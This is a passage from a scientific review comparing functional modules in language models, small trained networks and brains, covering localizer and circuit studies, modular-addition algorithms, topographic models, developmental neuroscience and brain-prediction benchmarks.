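Other researchers using different methods have reached less clear-cut conclusions. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adapted the localizer test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network. They gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the strings.

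Setting these units to zero badly impaired all ten models tested. The damaged models produced gibberish when asked to continue "The quick brown fox", whereas models with the same number of randomly chosen units disabled still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Disabling as few as 0.125% of units clearly lowered scores on grammar tests.

The same approach worked less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard and easy arithmetic to find counterparts of the multiple-demand network, and compared the standard stories about false beliefs and outdated photographs to find counterparts of the theory-of-mind network. Damaging the selected units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for the multiple-demand network and four of ten for theory of mind.

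None of these models had more than 13 billion weights, so specialised reasoning units might appear only in larger ones. A follow-up that included larger models makes this unlikely to be the main explanation. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied both reasoning localizers to 11 language models and five models that also handle images, with 3 to 90 billion weights. Disabling the selected units did not harm performance significantly more than disabling random units or the least responsive ones. On a mathematics test, disabling the least responsive units did the most harm. Disabling units from the arithmetic localizer also harmed performance on theory-of-mind questions more than disabling units from the theory-of-mind localizer.

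Four of the models in this follow-up are also among the six in which Han and colleagues found separate domains, so the difference between the results must come largely from the methods. A localizer selects units by how they respond, while attribution patching also requires them to influence the answer. The reasoning localizers were also narrow. The theory-of-mind one used only ten stories of each kind, and the arithmetic one only addition and subtraction.

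The two methods were also applied to different parts of the network. AlKhamissi and colleagues and Jamaa and colleagues took their units from the output of each transformer block, which is the residual stream. Setting one of these units to zero erases everything earlier layers contributed to it. Han and colleagues interfered with neurons inside the feed-forward layers, which are only one of the components that add to the stream.

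Hanna and colleagues raise a more serious objection to the localizer results for language. In a typical language model, a few units have activities up to 20 times larger than those of other units in the same layer, and just recording their values less precisely can ruin the model. A method that looks for large differences in activity is likely to pick out these units, and zeroing them would break the model whether or not they were involved in language.

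This objection fits a difference in the effects of damage. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails at any task presented in words. People with damage to the language network, however, can often still do arithmetic and reason about other minds. Han and colleagues likewise found that damaging a model's language neurons left reasoning almost intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues probably found units that a model needs to handle text at all, whereas Han and colleagues probably found neurons that decide points of grammar and word meaning. Zeroing alone doesn't explain the difference, because Han and colleagues still found selective effects when they also tried zeroing their neurons in Qwen2.5-32B.

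### Circuits for grammar and reasoning

Hanna and colleagues looked for whole circuits, which include attention heads and the connections between components as well as feed-forward layers. In this work, a task's circuit is a small part of the network that can do the task almost as well as the whole model. To test a candidate, they let the circuit process the normal prompt and gave everything outside it activity from an altered prompt. For "The keys on the cabinet", the altered prompt would be "The key on the cabinet". If $m$ is the whole model's preference for the right answer, $m_C$ the preference with only the circuit working normally, and $m_\varnothing$ the preference with nothing working normally, the circuit's faithfulness is

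$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}$$

Suppose the model's preference for "are" over "is" measures 0.8 on the normal prompt and −0.8 on the altered one. A circuit that restores the preference to 0.56 recovers 1.36 of the 1.6 difference, which gives it a faithfulness of 0.85. The researchers required this level and kept adding the most important connections until a circuit reached it.

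The study covered circuits for ten main tasks in five models of two to eight billion weights. Five tasks were about the form of language, such as agreement, word categories and the plurals of invented words. The other five used language to do something else, such as comparing years, naming capitals or keeping track of which object is in which box. If models had a unified language network, the circuits for the first five tasks should overlap strongly with each other and little with the circuits for the other five.

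The results gave little sign of such a network. The median overlap was 15% between two tasks about form, 11% between two of the other tasks, and 11% between tasks from different groups. Every circuit contained every feed-forward layer, and connections between these layers made up most of what all the circuits shared. Removing this shared part reduced the median overlap across all tasks only from 11% to 10%.

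The tasks divided more clearly when Hanna and colleagues used the circuit for one task to perform another. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between tasks about form and 0.14 between the other tasks, compared with only 0.01 or 0.05 from one group to the other, depending on the direction. All these values are low, but when the researchers clustered the tasks by this measure, the five tasks about form grouped together. The separation was clearest when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

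This is closer to the findings of Han and colleagues than it first appears, because in both studies domains separate more clearly by their effects on performance than by counts of shared parts. Counting weights all neurons equally, but performance depends mainly on the crucial ones. The number of neurons selected also matters. The neuron circuits of Hanna and colleagues covered a large part of the model, while Han and colleagues took the top 0.1%. When Han and colleagues widened their selection to 5%, most of the difference in overlap disappeared, so a study with still larger sets would be unlikely to find much difference.

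The choice of tasks probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. Three of the eight language tasks in the newer study are variants of one problem, matching a noun to "this" or "these", and nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic. Near-duplicates raise the average overlap within a domain. Hanna and colleagues saw this effect in the 43% overlap between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, also found shared units for closely related grammatical tasks. A stricter test of a language module would compare tasks as different as agreement and word categories, and report their overlap separately.

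The second group of tasks in the older study was also very mixed. Han and colleagues would put comparing years and naming capitals in different domains, or in none of their four, so low overlap between these tasks is not evidence against separate domains of reasoning.

### Modules without a list of tasks

All these studies began with abilities that the researchers had chosen. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for modules without choosing abilities first. They recorded neuron activity in every layer of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, as the models processed a broad selection of texts. An algorithm then sorted the neurons and texts into modules, so that each module paired some neurons with the texts that activated them most. The algorithm moved one neuron or text at a time to whichever module most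 improved a score, which was the average activity within modules multiplied by a measure of how evenly sized the modules were.

Yu and colleagues report that the modules correspond to recognisable topics and have a clear arrangement within the model. However, their method assumes that modules do not overlap, because it assigns every neuron to exactly one. The researchers also set the number of modules in advance, at 5, 10, 15 or 20. Their method scored higher than standard clustering algorithms on a measure it was designed to maximise. Posani and colleagues compared their clusters of mouse neurons with clusters from artificial data that had no groups in it, and a similar check would help here.

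The grouping is also based on which neurons are active together, not on what they contribute to an answer, so damaging two neurons in the same module might impair different abilities.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied Llama and two models derived from it, using 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. They used ChatGPT 3.5 to label the mental skills each question required, such as planning or working memory. To find out which parts of a model each set of questions depended on, they pruned the model, removing the weights that seemed least important for those questions, and recorded how much of each block of weights remained.

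They then linked skills to blocks through the questions and looked for communities of skills that depended on similar blocks. These communities didn't match standard categories such as memory, language and social cognition. Further training on only the blocks associated with a skill was not clearly better than training the same number of randomly chosen blocks, and training all the blocks worked best. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that language models lack the focal specialisation of the human brain and are more like the brains of birds and small mammals, in which, they think, abilities depend more on interaction between regions.

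The study measured whole blocks of weights, so it had little chance of detecting modules like those of Han and colleagues, whose four domains occupy mostly different neurons within the same layers. It also linked skills to blocks only indirectly. If most questions need both reasoning and working memory, the two skills will appear to depend on the same blocks even if the model uses entirely different neurons for each. Labels from ChatGPT 3.5 add further uncertainty. The result is evidence against large, separate regions for each skill, but it provides little evidence about specialisation among neurons.

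### Mixture-of-experts models

Some language models have divisions built into their design. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Developers adopted this design mainly to save computation, since the other experts stay idle. The six models that Han and colleagues examined are ordinary ones, in which every neuron is available for every token.

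An expert is not necessarily a module, because one expert might serve several unrelated abilities, or a single ability might depend on many experts. Developers choose the number of experts, but training normally determines what each one does, though developers can encourage a particular division. Han and colleagues cite a study in which AlKhamissi and others induced experts to specialise like human brain networks, which preserved the model's performance on reasoning and made its behaviour easier to steer.

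Experts, like single units, are numbered arbitrarily. To find out whether the same experts recur across models, researchers would have to match them by the tokens they receive and then check whether disabling matched experts impairs the same abilities.

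## Experiments that change training or development

Han and colleagues found a similar division of work in six language models, but we can't tell why from the similarity alone. To find out what produces modules, researchers have to change one condition and see whether the modules still appear. In artificial networks, they can change the tasks, the wiring or the penalty on connections. Evidence about brains comes from surgery on young animals, blindness and people who lost half of their cortex in childhood.

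### Networks that learn several tasks at once

The human brain handles faces and other objects in partly separate patches of cortex. Perhaps the two tasks need such different computations that any system that does both well will separate them. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with ordinary image networks. One network learned to tell people's faces apart, another to name kinds of object, and a third to do both. The third network's design did not reserve units for either task.

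The object network did poorly on faces and the face network did poorly on objects, so the features learned for one task were not enough for the other. Dobs and colleagues then ranked the filters in each layer of the third network by how much each task depended on them, and disabled the top 20% for one task at a time. In the later layers, disabling the face filters badly impaired face recognition but largely spared object recognition, and disabling the object filters had the opposite effect. The early layers served both tasks. Other visual categories also separated from objects, to varying degrees.

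The usual explanation for such a split is interference between tasks. If raising a certain weight reduces errors on faces but increases errors on objects, a unit that serves both tasks has to settle on a compromise that suits neither, while separate units avoid the conflict. On this account, a face module can form without a dedicated gene or a penalty on wiring, which fits Han and colleagues' argument that modules can arise without a brain's energy constraints.

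In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks. The units in these networks feed back into one another, so activity can persist over time. The tasks resembled those that neuroscientists give to monkeys, such as remembering a direction through a delay or responding in the direction opposite to a signal. The researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied within each task and found clusters of units that were mostly active in a few related tasks. Disabling a cluster impaired performance on those tasks much more than on the others.

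*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) examines what such clusters compute. Tasks that required memory for a direction all used the same ring of stable activity states, each representing one direction. Other tasks shared a decision-making mechanism. A cluster therefore performed one step that several tasks had in common, and ablating it impaired all of those tasks. *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (Johnston and Fusi) reports modules under a related condition, where the correct response to a stimulus depends on the context.

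Yang and colleagues found far less clustering when units could have negative activity, and Driscoll and colleagues found that clusters implemented the shared steps when activity had to be positive. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of why this constraint matters. They consider networks that use as little energy as possible and whose activity cannot be negative, and derive the exact conditions under which each neuron in the best linear network encodes a single variable.

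The small networks A and C show the idea. In A, one unit responds to circles and the other to red things, while each unit of C mixes the two. C's second unit has an activity of −0.71 for a circle that is not red. If activity can't be negative, 0.71 must be added to that unit's activity for every stimulus. If energy is the sum of squared activities over the four stimuli, A uses 4 and the adjusted C uses 6.

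Now suppose that every circle is red. C no longer needs the constant, both networks use 3, and separating colour from shape saves no energy. If circles of other colours occur but are rare, colour and shape are still statistically related, but C needs the constant again and uses more energy than the other network. So whether separation saves energy depends on which combinations occur, not on whether colour and shape are statistically independent. Two networks with the same tasks might therefore develop different modules because only one of them saw a few unusual examples.

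Networks sometimes fail to form a module that an engineer would expect. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) froze a trained network's weights and then searched for the smallest set of them that could still do one part of the task. They tested whether networks use different weights for different functions, and whether they use the same weights each time they perform the same function. Networks that learned both addition and multiplication used different weights for the two operations to a fair degree.

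In one test, a network had to add each of two pairs of numbers. A single adding module would have been enough, but the network learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. Driscoll and colleagues' networks did reuse their parts, possibly because their tasks shared the same inputs and outputs. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs, so a shared adder would have needed extra machinery to direct the numbers to it. A network can therefore contain two separately learned modules for one function, which complicates any count of how many modules two networks share.

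### Sparse wiring and scarce neurons

Brains have dense connections within regions and sparser ones between them. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, found that sparse connections between modules keep their functions apart only when the sparsity is extreme. Their longer study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), identified some of the reasons.

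In the basic version, two recurrent groups of 25 neurons each saw one handwritten digit. The right answer depended on the digits and on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). In principle, each group could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit, to indicate odd or even. The researchers varied the fraction $p$ of the 625 possible connections between the groups that were present. With dense connections inside each group, a standard measure of structural modularity is

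$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

$Q$ is 0 when the groups are fully connected to each other and approaches 0.5 as the connections between them disappear. With 10% of these connections (about 62), $Q$ is 0.41, which network scientists would call very modular, and with a single connection it is 0.498. At 10%, however, the groups were only weakly specialised, and each carried a good deal of information about the other's digit. Specialisation rose sharply only as $Q$ came close to its maximum.

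Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a separate decoder to recover the digits from each group's activity, ablated one group at a time, and checked how a group's activity changed when only one of the digits changed. The three measures agreed. In their 2021 paper, they concluded that a connectome is not enough to tell how a brain divides into functional modules.

Other factors besides sparse connections affected specialisation. When the two digits were often the same, the groups did not specialise, because knowing one digit revealed much about the other. They specialised more when one group saw digits and the other saw letters. If both groups saw both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and specialisation appeared when a group became too small to recognise both digits by itself. The degree of specialisation also changed within a single trial, as the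 groups exchanged information. Networks this small may exaggerate the effect of scarce connections and neurons, but the experiment separates causes that always occur together in a brain.

Other work has produced modules with different pressures. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports that penalizing the use of many connections is enough to produce modules in networks that learn several tasks, though the effects depend on the layer. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), Qian, Liang and Fiete obtained modular wiring with a penalty based on the random variability of neurons' firing. *Functional connectivity modules in recurrent neural networks* (2023) traces groups of units with correlated activity to asymmetries in the input connections. Because several pressures can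 produce modules, finding modules in a brain does not show which pressure produced them.

### One arithmetic task and its algorithms

Two networks trained on the same task may divide it up differently if they solve it by different methods. Arithmetic is useful for studying this because researchers can train very small networks on it and sometimes work out the whole calculation they perform.

The most studied task is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number $n$. With $n = 13$, for example, 9 + 7 = 16 gives 3. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) found that a small transformer did this by placing the numbers around circles. With $n = 13$, neighbouring numbers on the simplest circle are 360/13, or 27.7, degrees apart, so 9 is at 249 degrees and 7 is at 194 degrees. Adding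 the angles gives 443 degrees, which is the same as 83 degrees, the position of 3.

The network gives every candidate answer $c$ a score that is highest when $c$ sits at the summed angle. One circle alone gives a poor margin, because the neighbours of the right answer score nearly as well. Networks therefore use several circles, each with its own frequency $f$, which sets how many steps of 27.7 degrees separate consecutive numbers. The total score is

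$$s(c) = \sum_f \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f\,(a+b-c)}{n}\right)$$

With frequencies 1 and 5, the scores for 9 + 7 are as follows (totals calculated before rounding).

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.89 | −0.75 | 0.14 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 0 or 6 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 7 or 12 | −0.35 | −0.97 | −1.33 |
| 8 or 11 | −0.75 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
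| 9 or 10 | −0.97 | −0.35 | −1.33 |

On frequency 1 alone, the right answer beats its closest rivals by only 0.11. With both frequencies, the margin is 1.31.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks have two ways of combining the numbers on a circle. The "clock" adds the angles, as above. The "pizza" takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For example, 9 and 7 have the same answer as 0 and 3, which is 3, and the midpoints of these pairs lie in exactly opposite directions from the centre, at 222 and 42 degrees. All pairs with the answer 3 have midpoints on the line through these two points, so a later step can read the answer from the line. The method works badly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where the lines for all the answers meet. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is only 0.12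 from the centre on the first circle, but 0.57 on the circle with frequency 5.

The method a network learned seemed to depend on its design. Transformers that could learn where to attend used the clock method, while those with fixed, uniform attention used the pizza method. Some networks appeared to contain both, which would mean that even a simple task does not determine a single algorithm.

Chughtai and colleagues studied the related task of combining reorderings of five objects, and counted the families of matrices that networks used in 50 training runs differing only in their seed. Most runs used two families, but some used more. The two most common families were one that uses single numbers and one that uses four-by-four matrices, while the family with the largest matrices never appeared. The choice of families therefore varied randomly between runs, but some families were much more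 likely than others. In the network they analyzed in most detail, 7 of the 128 hidden units were used for the single-number family, 119 were used for the four-by-four family, and two were always off.

Researchers disagree even about what these networks compute. Stander and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, examined networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and concluded that they sort the reorderings into groups, without matrix multiplication. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried to unify these accounts. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it leaves a remainder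 of 10 when divided by 13, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists, so the number must be 10.

The theorem needs $n$ to split into factors, as 91 does, but networks also learn to add when $n$ is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks use an approximate version of the theorem. In the example with 13, the three highest scores on frequency 1 belong to 2, 3 and 4, and the three highest on frequency 5 belong to 3, 8 and 11. Each frequency narrows the answer to three candidates, and only 3 is in both groups. If they are right, clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same method.

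They tested networks with one to four layers across many settings, sizes and seeds. Replacing the neurons' inputs with simple waves of the predicted form usually didn't reduce accuracy, although transformers needed some extra terms after the first layer. They also proved that a few frequencies are enough. With four frequencies chosen at random and $n = 59$, the right answer outscores every other by at least a tenth of the highest possible score at least half the time. Making $n$ a hundred times as large raises the required number only to eight. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew similarly slowly.

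The unification has limits. One-layer networks that could not learn their own codes for the input numbers used every available frequency. Adding a layer or a learnable code reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. The plan also leaves open which frequencies a network will use, so it supports only the weak form of universality.

Some of the same researchers later went further and argued that the clock does not arise in practice (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the shape that each group's activity formed over all possible inputs. In the models that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock and a pizza, the shape was the same flat disc, with two directions accounting for over 99% of the variation. Adding two points on a circle, as the pizza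 does, produces this disc.

They then compared designs across many seeds (703 networks in total according to the main text, or 703 of each design according to the appendix). Networks with learnable attention and networks with uniform attention were almost indistinguishable in where their neurons responded most strongly. A fourth design, which receives the two numbers side by side without first adding their codes, formed a different shape, a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which needs four directions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a flattened torus and treat both as one class, but one could equally say that a small change in design changed the geometry. Their strongest evidence also concerns the first layer, whereas McCracken and colleagues found clock-style sums of angles in the later layers of transformers.

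Two networks that looked like clear counterexamples to universality thus turned out to be very similar when researchers compared groups of neurons. The structure of the task seems to strongly influence the representation a network learns. A well-known theory of classifiers predicts that a network with 59 possible answers will spread them evenly over 58 dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that networks trained on modular addition repeatedly settle on a two-dimensional circle instead, which matches the way the numbers wrap around.

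### Units laid out on a sheet

The experiments described so far cannot explain topography, because the units in an ordinary layer have no positions. *Growing Brains* (2023) gave the neurons of a recurrent network positions in space and penalised connections by their length as well as their strength. Neurons with similar functions then gathered together. Penalising strength alone did not have this effect, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves that penalty unchanged. When length is also penalised, the swap matters because it usually makes some connections longer.

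The wiring-minimization explanation of brain regions is that fibres take up space and use energy, so cells that exchange many signals should lie close together. Calculating the total length of wire in a large network is awkward, so many researchers instead reward the network for smoothness, meaning that neighbouring units respond alike.

Margalit and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for functional organization in early and higher ventral visual cortex*, placed the units of each layer of a vision network on a sheet. They trained the network to match different views of the same picture while keeping the responses of nearby units similar. An early layer developed orderly maps of edge angles, like those in the brain's first visual area, and a late layer developed patches for categories such as faces. One rule therefore produced two kinds of organisation that neuroscientists had often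 explained separately. *TopoLM* (2024) extended the rule to a language model.

These models used a separate sheet for every layer. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, put vision, hearing and language on a single sheet. They began with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an existing model that accepts pictures, sound and text, and trained it further on about 4,500 videos to minimise

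$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spatial}}$$

The first term keeps the answers close to those of the original model. The second is small when the pairs of units that lie closest together have the most strongly correlated activity, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

The new model, Topo-Omni, had patches that preferred faces, scenes, objects, written words, voices or sentences, although the researchers supplied no brain data or category labels. Ablating the 10% of vision units that were most selective for faces reduced face identification almost to zero but had little effect on performance with bodies, scenes and objects. Pushing the activity of face units in the "face" direction made the model report a face in almost every picture. Measured in units of the spread of responses, the strength of the preference was 1.39 for sentences over made-up words, 0.36 for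 faces over objects and 0.15 for the theory-of-mind stories.

A second copy of the model had the same extra training without the spatial term. It reproduced the response profiles of human visual regions about as well as Topo-Omni did, and it was almost equally accurate on a test that combines pictures, sound and text (43.70% against 43.78%). The spatial term had gathered similar units into compact patches, but the functions were apparently there without it, so in this case, at least, a penalty on distance explains a module's location but not its existence.

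AlKhamissi and colleagues also chose part of the layout. They placed the vision and hearing parts side by side and the language part above them, so the separation of the senses on the sheet was built in. The model does not reproduce the relative positions of human regions. A smoothness rule could hardly do so, because a mirror image of any layout is just as smooth as the original. Something else must explain why the face area is in roughly the same place in nearly everyone.

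### Sharp modules from smooth gradients

Human brains may develop the same regions because every growing brain sets up a chemical or physical gradient in the same direction. Gradients are smooth, but modules often have sharp borders. *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients* (Khona, Chandra and Fiete, *Nature*, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a smooth gradient produces modules with sharp borders.

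Their main example is grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. These cells belong to a few modules, each with its own spacing, so the spacing changes in steps along the tissue even though many other properties of the cells vary gradually.

In the model, nearby cells compete, which produces repeating patterns, much as similar competition may produce a cheetah's spots. The interactions favour several spacings at once, and the one that grows fastest dominates. In an invented example, position $x$ runs from 0 to 1 along the tissue, a narrow spacing grows at a rate of $1 - 0.5x$, and a wide one grows at $0.7 + 0.1x$. Both rates change smoothly, but a sharp border appears at $x = 0.5$ because the narrow spacing grows faster below that point and the wide one grows faster above it. The researchers call this peak selection.

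The number of modules depends on how many times the winner changes along the gradient, and stretching the tissue does not alter that. According to MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, a mouse and a human could therefore form the same number of modules with the same rules. The model also predicts simple ratios between the spacings. Khona told MIT News that there may be no gene whose activity changes abruptly at a border. If the model is right, genes could make modules recur in every individual without containing a plan of them. It is unknown whether the same mechanism forms areas such as the face area.

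### Brains with altered experience or wiring

Experience strongly affects whether the face area develops. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, raised a few macaques that never saw a face. The staff who cared for them wore masks, but the monkeys had plenty of other things to look at. The monkeys did not develop the usual face patches, although they did develop patches for other categories and normal maps of the visual field. Unlike ordinary young monkeys, they did not look at faces more than at other things.

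Genes alone therefore do not produce a face module in these animals. Arcaro and colleagues suggest how experience could still produce one in the same place in each animal. The map of the visual field is present at birth, and infants who look straight at faces always see them with the same part of that map. The inherited map and the shared habit would together fix the module's location, without any gene having to specify faces.

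Studies of blind people complicate this. *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity in the lateral fusiform gyrus* (Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues, 2020) reports that when people blind from birth felt 3D-printed models, faces produced a stronger response than other objects in about the place where sighted people have their face area. These participants had never looked at anything, so the habit of looking can't be the whole explanation, although they had touched faces. The two results are compatible if some experience of faces is necessary but long-range connections to the rest of the brain also help determine where the face area develops.

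Reading provides a cleaner test of the role of genes, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and there has been little time for a region to evolve for it. Yet literate adults have a patch that responds preferentially to written words, in much the same place on the underside of the left hemisphere. In *A ventral visual stream reading center independent of visual experience*, Reich, Szwed and colleagues (2011) found that people blind from birth activated almost the same spot when they read Braille by touch. Kim, Kanjlia and colleagues (2017) disagreed that the area does the same job in both groups. In *Development of the Visual Word Form Area Requires Visual Experience*, they report that it also responded to the grammar of spoken sentences in blind readers but not in sighted readers, so its function may differ even though its location is similar.

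Wiring is a likely reason for the common location. For *Connectivity precedes function in the development of the visual word form area*, Saygin, Osher and colleagues (2016) scanned children at about age five, before they could read, and again at about eight. A child's pattern of connections at five predicted where the word patch would later appear. This is a correlation, but reading can't have produced the connections because they were there first.

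In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) surgically redirected fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway that normally carries sound. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to edges at particular angles, arranged in a map like the one in visual cortex. In a companion study, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) showed that ferrets rewired this way responded as if they saw light that reached only the rerouted pathway. The function of a piece of sensory cortex therefore depends heavily on its input. But the new maps were less orderly than normal ones, so the tissue was not completely interchangeable.

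Surgery for severe epilepsy sometimes removes or disconnects a whole hemisphere. In *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere*, Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had this operation as children. The remaining hemisphere contained all the large networks the researchers looked for, with normal connections within each network and unusually strong ones between them. The organization of the networks evidently survives the loss of half the tissue. However, each hemisphere normally contains a version of most of these networks, so the operation may have left existing ones in place. People who recovered well were also probably more likely to take part.

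Language is a harder case because it usually depends mainly on the left side of the brain. *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language areas* (Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues, 2022) describes a woman who had lacked a left temporal lobe since early in life. Her language was normal and relied on the right hemisphere. Her left frontal lobe was intact and responded to difficult tasks of other kinds, but not to language. One part of a network may therefore need signals from another part to develop, though a study of one person cannot show how general this is.

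### What brains share and what training runs share

The ferrets, the monkeys and the blind readers all had the normal genome of their species, along with its body plan, its growth gradients and most of its long-range fibres. An altered upbringing can therefore show that a module needs experience, as it did for faces, but not that experience would be enough to produce the module in a brain built to a different plan. Twin studies, which suggest that genes affect the layout of activity more than its geometry, have the same limit.

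Training runs share a design, an optimiser and usually the same examples, so a module that recurs across runs may depend on some detail of the shared data. No two people see the same faces or hear the same sentences, so a module that recurs in people has developed despite different experiences. It may still have a genetic cause, which a module in a network cannot. Because each kind of system lacks one of the other's main confounds, a module that appears in both is more informative than one that appears in only one of them.

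The advantage of networks is that researchers can change the shared conditions separately. Allowing negative activity weakened the clusters in recurrent networks, and presenting two numbers side by side turned a disc into a torus. Both changes are to the design, not the task, and a designer could make either without intending to affect the modules. Bali and colleagues' result on weight decay shows the same for the optimiser. Separately trained networks may therefore develop the same modules partly because engineers have settled on similar habits.

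Networks whose units are arranged on a sheet could help separate the influences on where patches form. In a brain, signals from the eyes always arrive at the same edge of the cortex. Researchers could fix the point where input enters the sheet, add a gradient across the sheet, and vary only the random seed to see whether patches form in the same places. If they do, researchers could then remove the fixed entry point or the gradient to test which one determines their location.

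## Artificial networks compared directly with brains

Separately trained networks share part of their activity patterns, and so do people who look at the same pictures. Huh and colleagues speculated that brains and networks may be approaching the same representations. Mineault (2026) notes in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that neuroscience would have to change drastically if this hypothesis held exactly in the brain. To test the idea, researchers give people and networks the same images or sentences and calculate how well activity in one predicts activity in the other. The predictions are now very good in parts of the visual system, but good predictions can arise without shared modules.

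### Prediction scores and their ceiling

Suppose a person in a scanner looks at 800 photographs and a network processes the same ones. For each voxel, researchers look for a weighted sum of the network's units that reproduces the voxel's responses. They use linear prediction with a penalty on large weights, a method known as ridge regression, and fit the weights on only some of the photographs, say 640. If $X$ holds the network's activity for those 640 and $y$ the voxel's responses to them, the weights are

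$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\; \lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to the other 160 photographs.

Even a perfect model would score below 1, because a voxel responds slightly differently each time a person sees the same picture. Researchers usually measure how well a person's responses repeat and treat that as the highest score a model could reach. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, argue that this ceiling is too high for a model of brains in general, because people's brains differ for reasons other than noise and so another human brain wouldn't reach it either. Under their proposed test, a model passes if it differs from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. They calculate a score for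 every pair of brains and for the model with each brain, then check statistically whether the two sets of scores differ. A full pass also requires the model to behave like a person or animal.

Both kinds of score need a correction for noise. Feather and colleagues divide the raw correlation by the square root of the product of two consistencies, that of the voxel's responses and that of the fitted predictions. In an invented example, a network predicts a region's responses with a correlation of 0.36, and other people's brains predict them with a correlation of 0.40. If the two consistencies are 0.64 and 0.81 in both cases, the divisor is 0.72, and the scores become 0.50 and 0.56. The network's score is only half the perfect score of 1, but it is 90% of the score for other people's brains.

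Feather and colleagues report figures close to 90% for the object-recognition area of monkeys, for human responses to natural images and for mouse visual cortex. Models fall clearly short in part of the monkey frontal lobe, in human hearing and in language. Where models come close to the ceiling, the researchers recommend harder tests, because sparse or noisy recordings also lower the agreement between brains, which makes the test easier to pass. With only a few animals, a statistical test may also miss a real difference between model and brain, so passing is weak evidence that they are equivalent.

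*Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) reports that networks predict brains much better than brains predict networks. A network may therefore contain most of what a scan can detect in a brain region, along with much that does not show up in the scan. Noise and low scan resolution probably account for some of this asymmetry.

### Universal dimensions of vision networks

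A single score for a whole network doesn't show which part of its activity resembles the brain's. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, scored more than 200,000 parts separately. They divided each layer's activity into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them. For each of these dimensions $d$, they calculated two scores:

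$$U_d = \operatorname{median}_m\,(r_{d,m}), \qquad B_d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{d,i}$$

Universality, $U_d$, measures how well other networks predict activity along dimension $d$, where $r_{d,m}$ is the correlation between the actual activity and the prediction from network $m$. Brain similarity, $B_d$, uses the same measure, but with predictions from the visual cortex of each of $n$ people. The brain scans came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large public collection, and covered 872 photographs that eight people had all seen.

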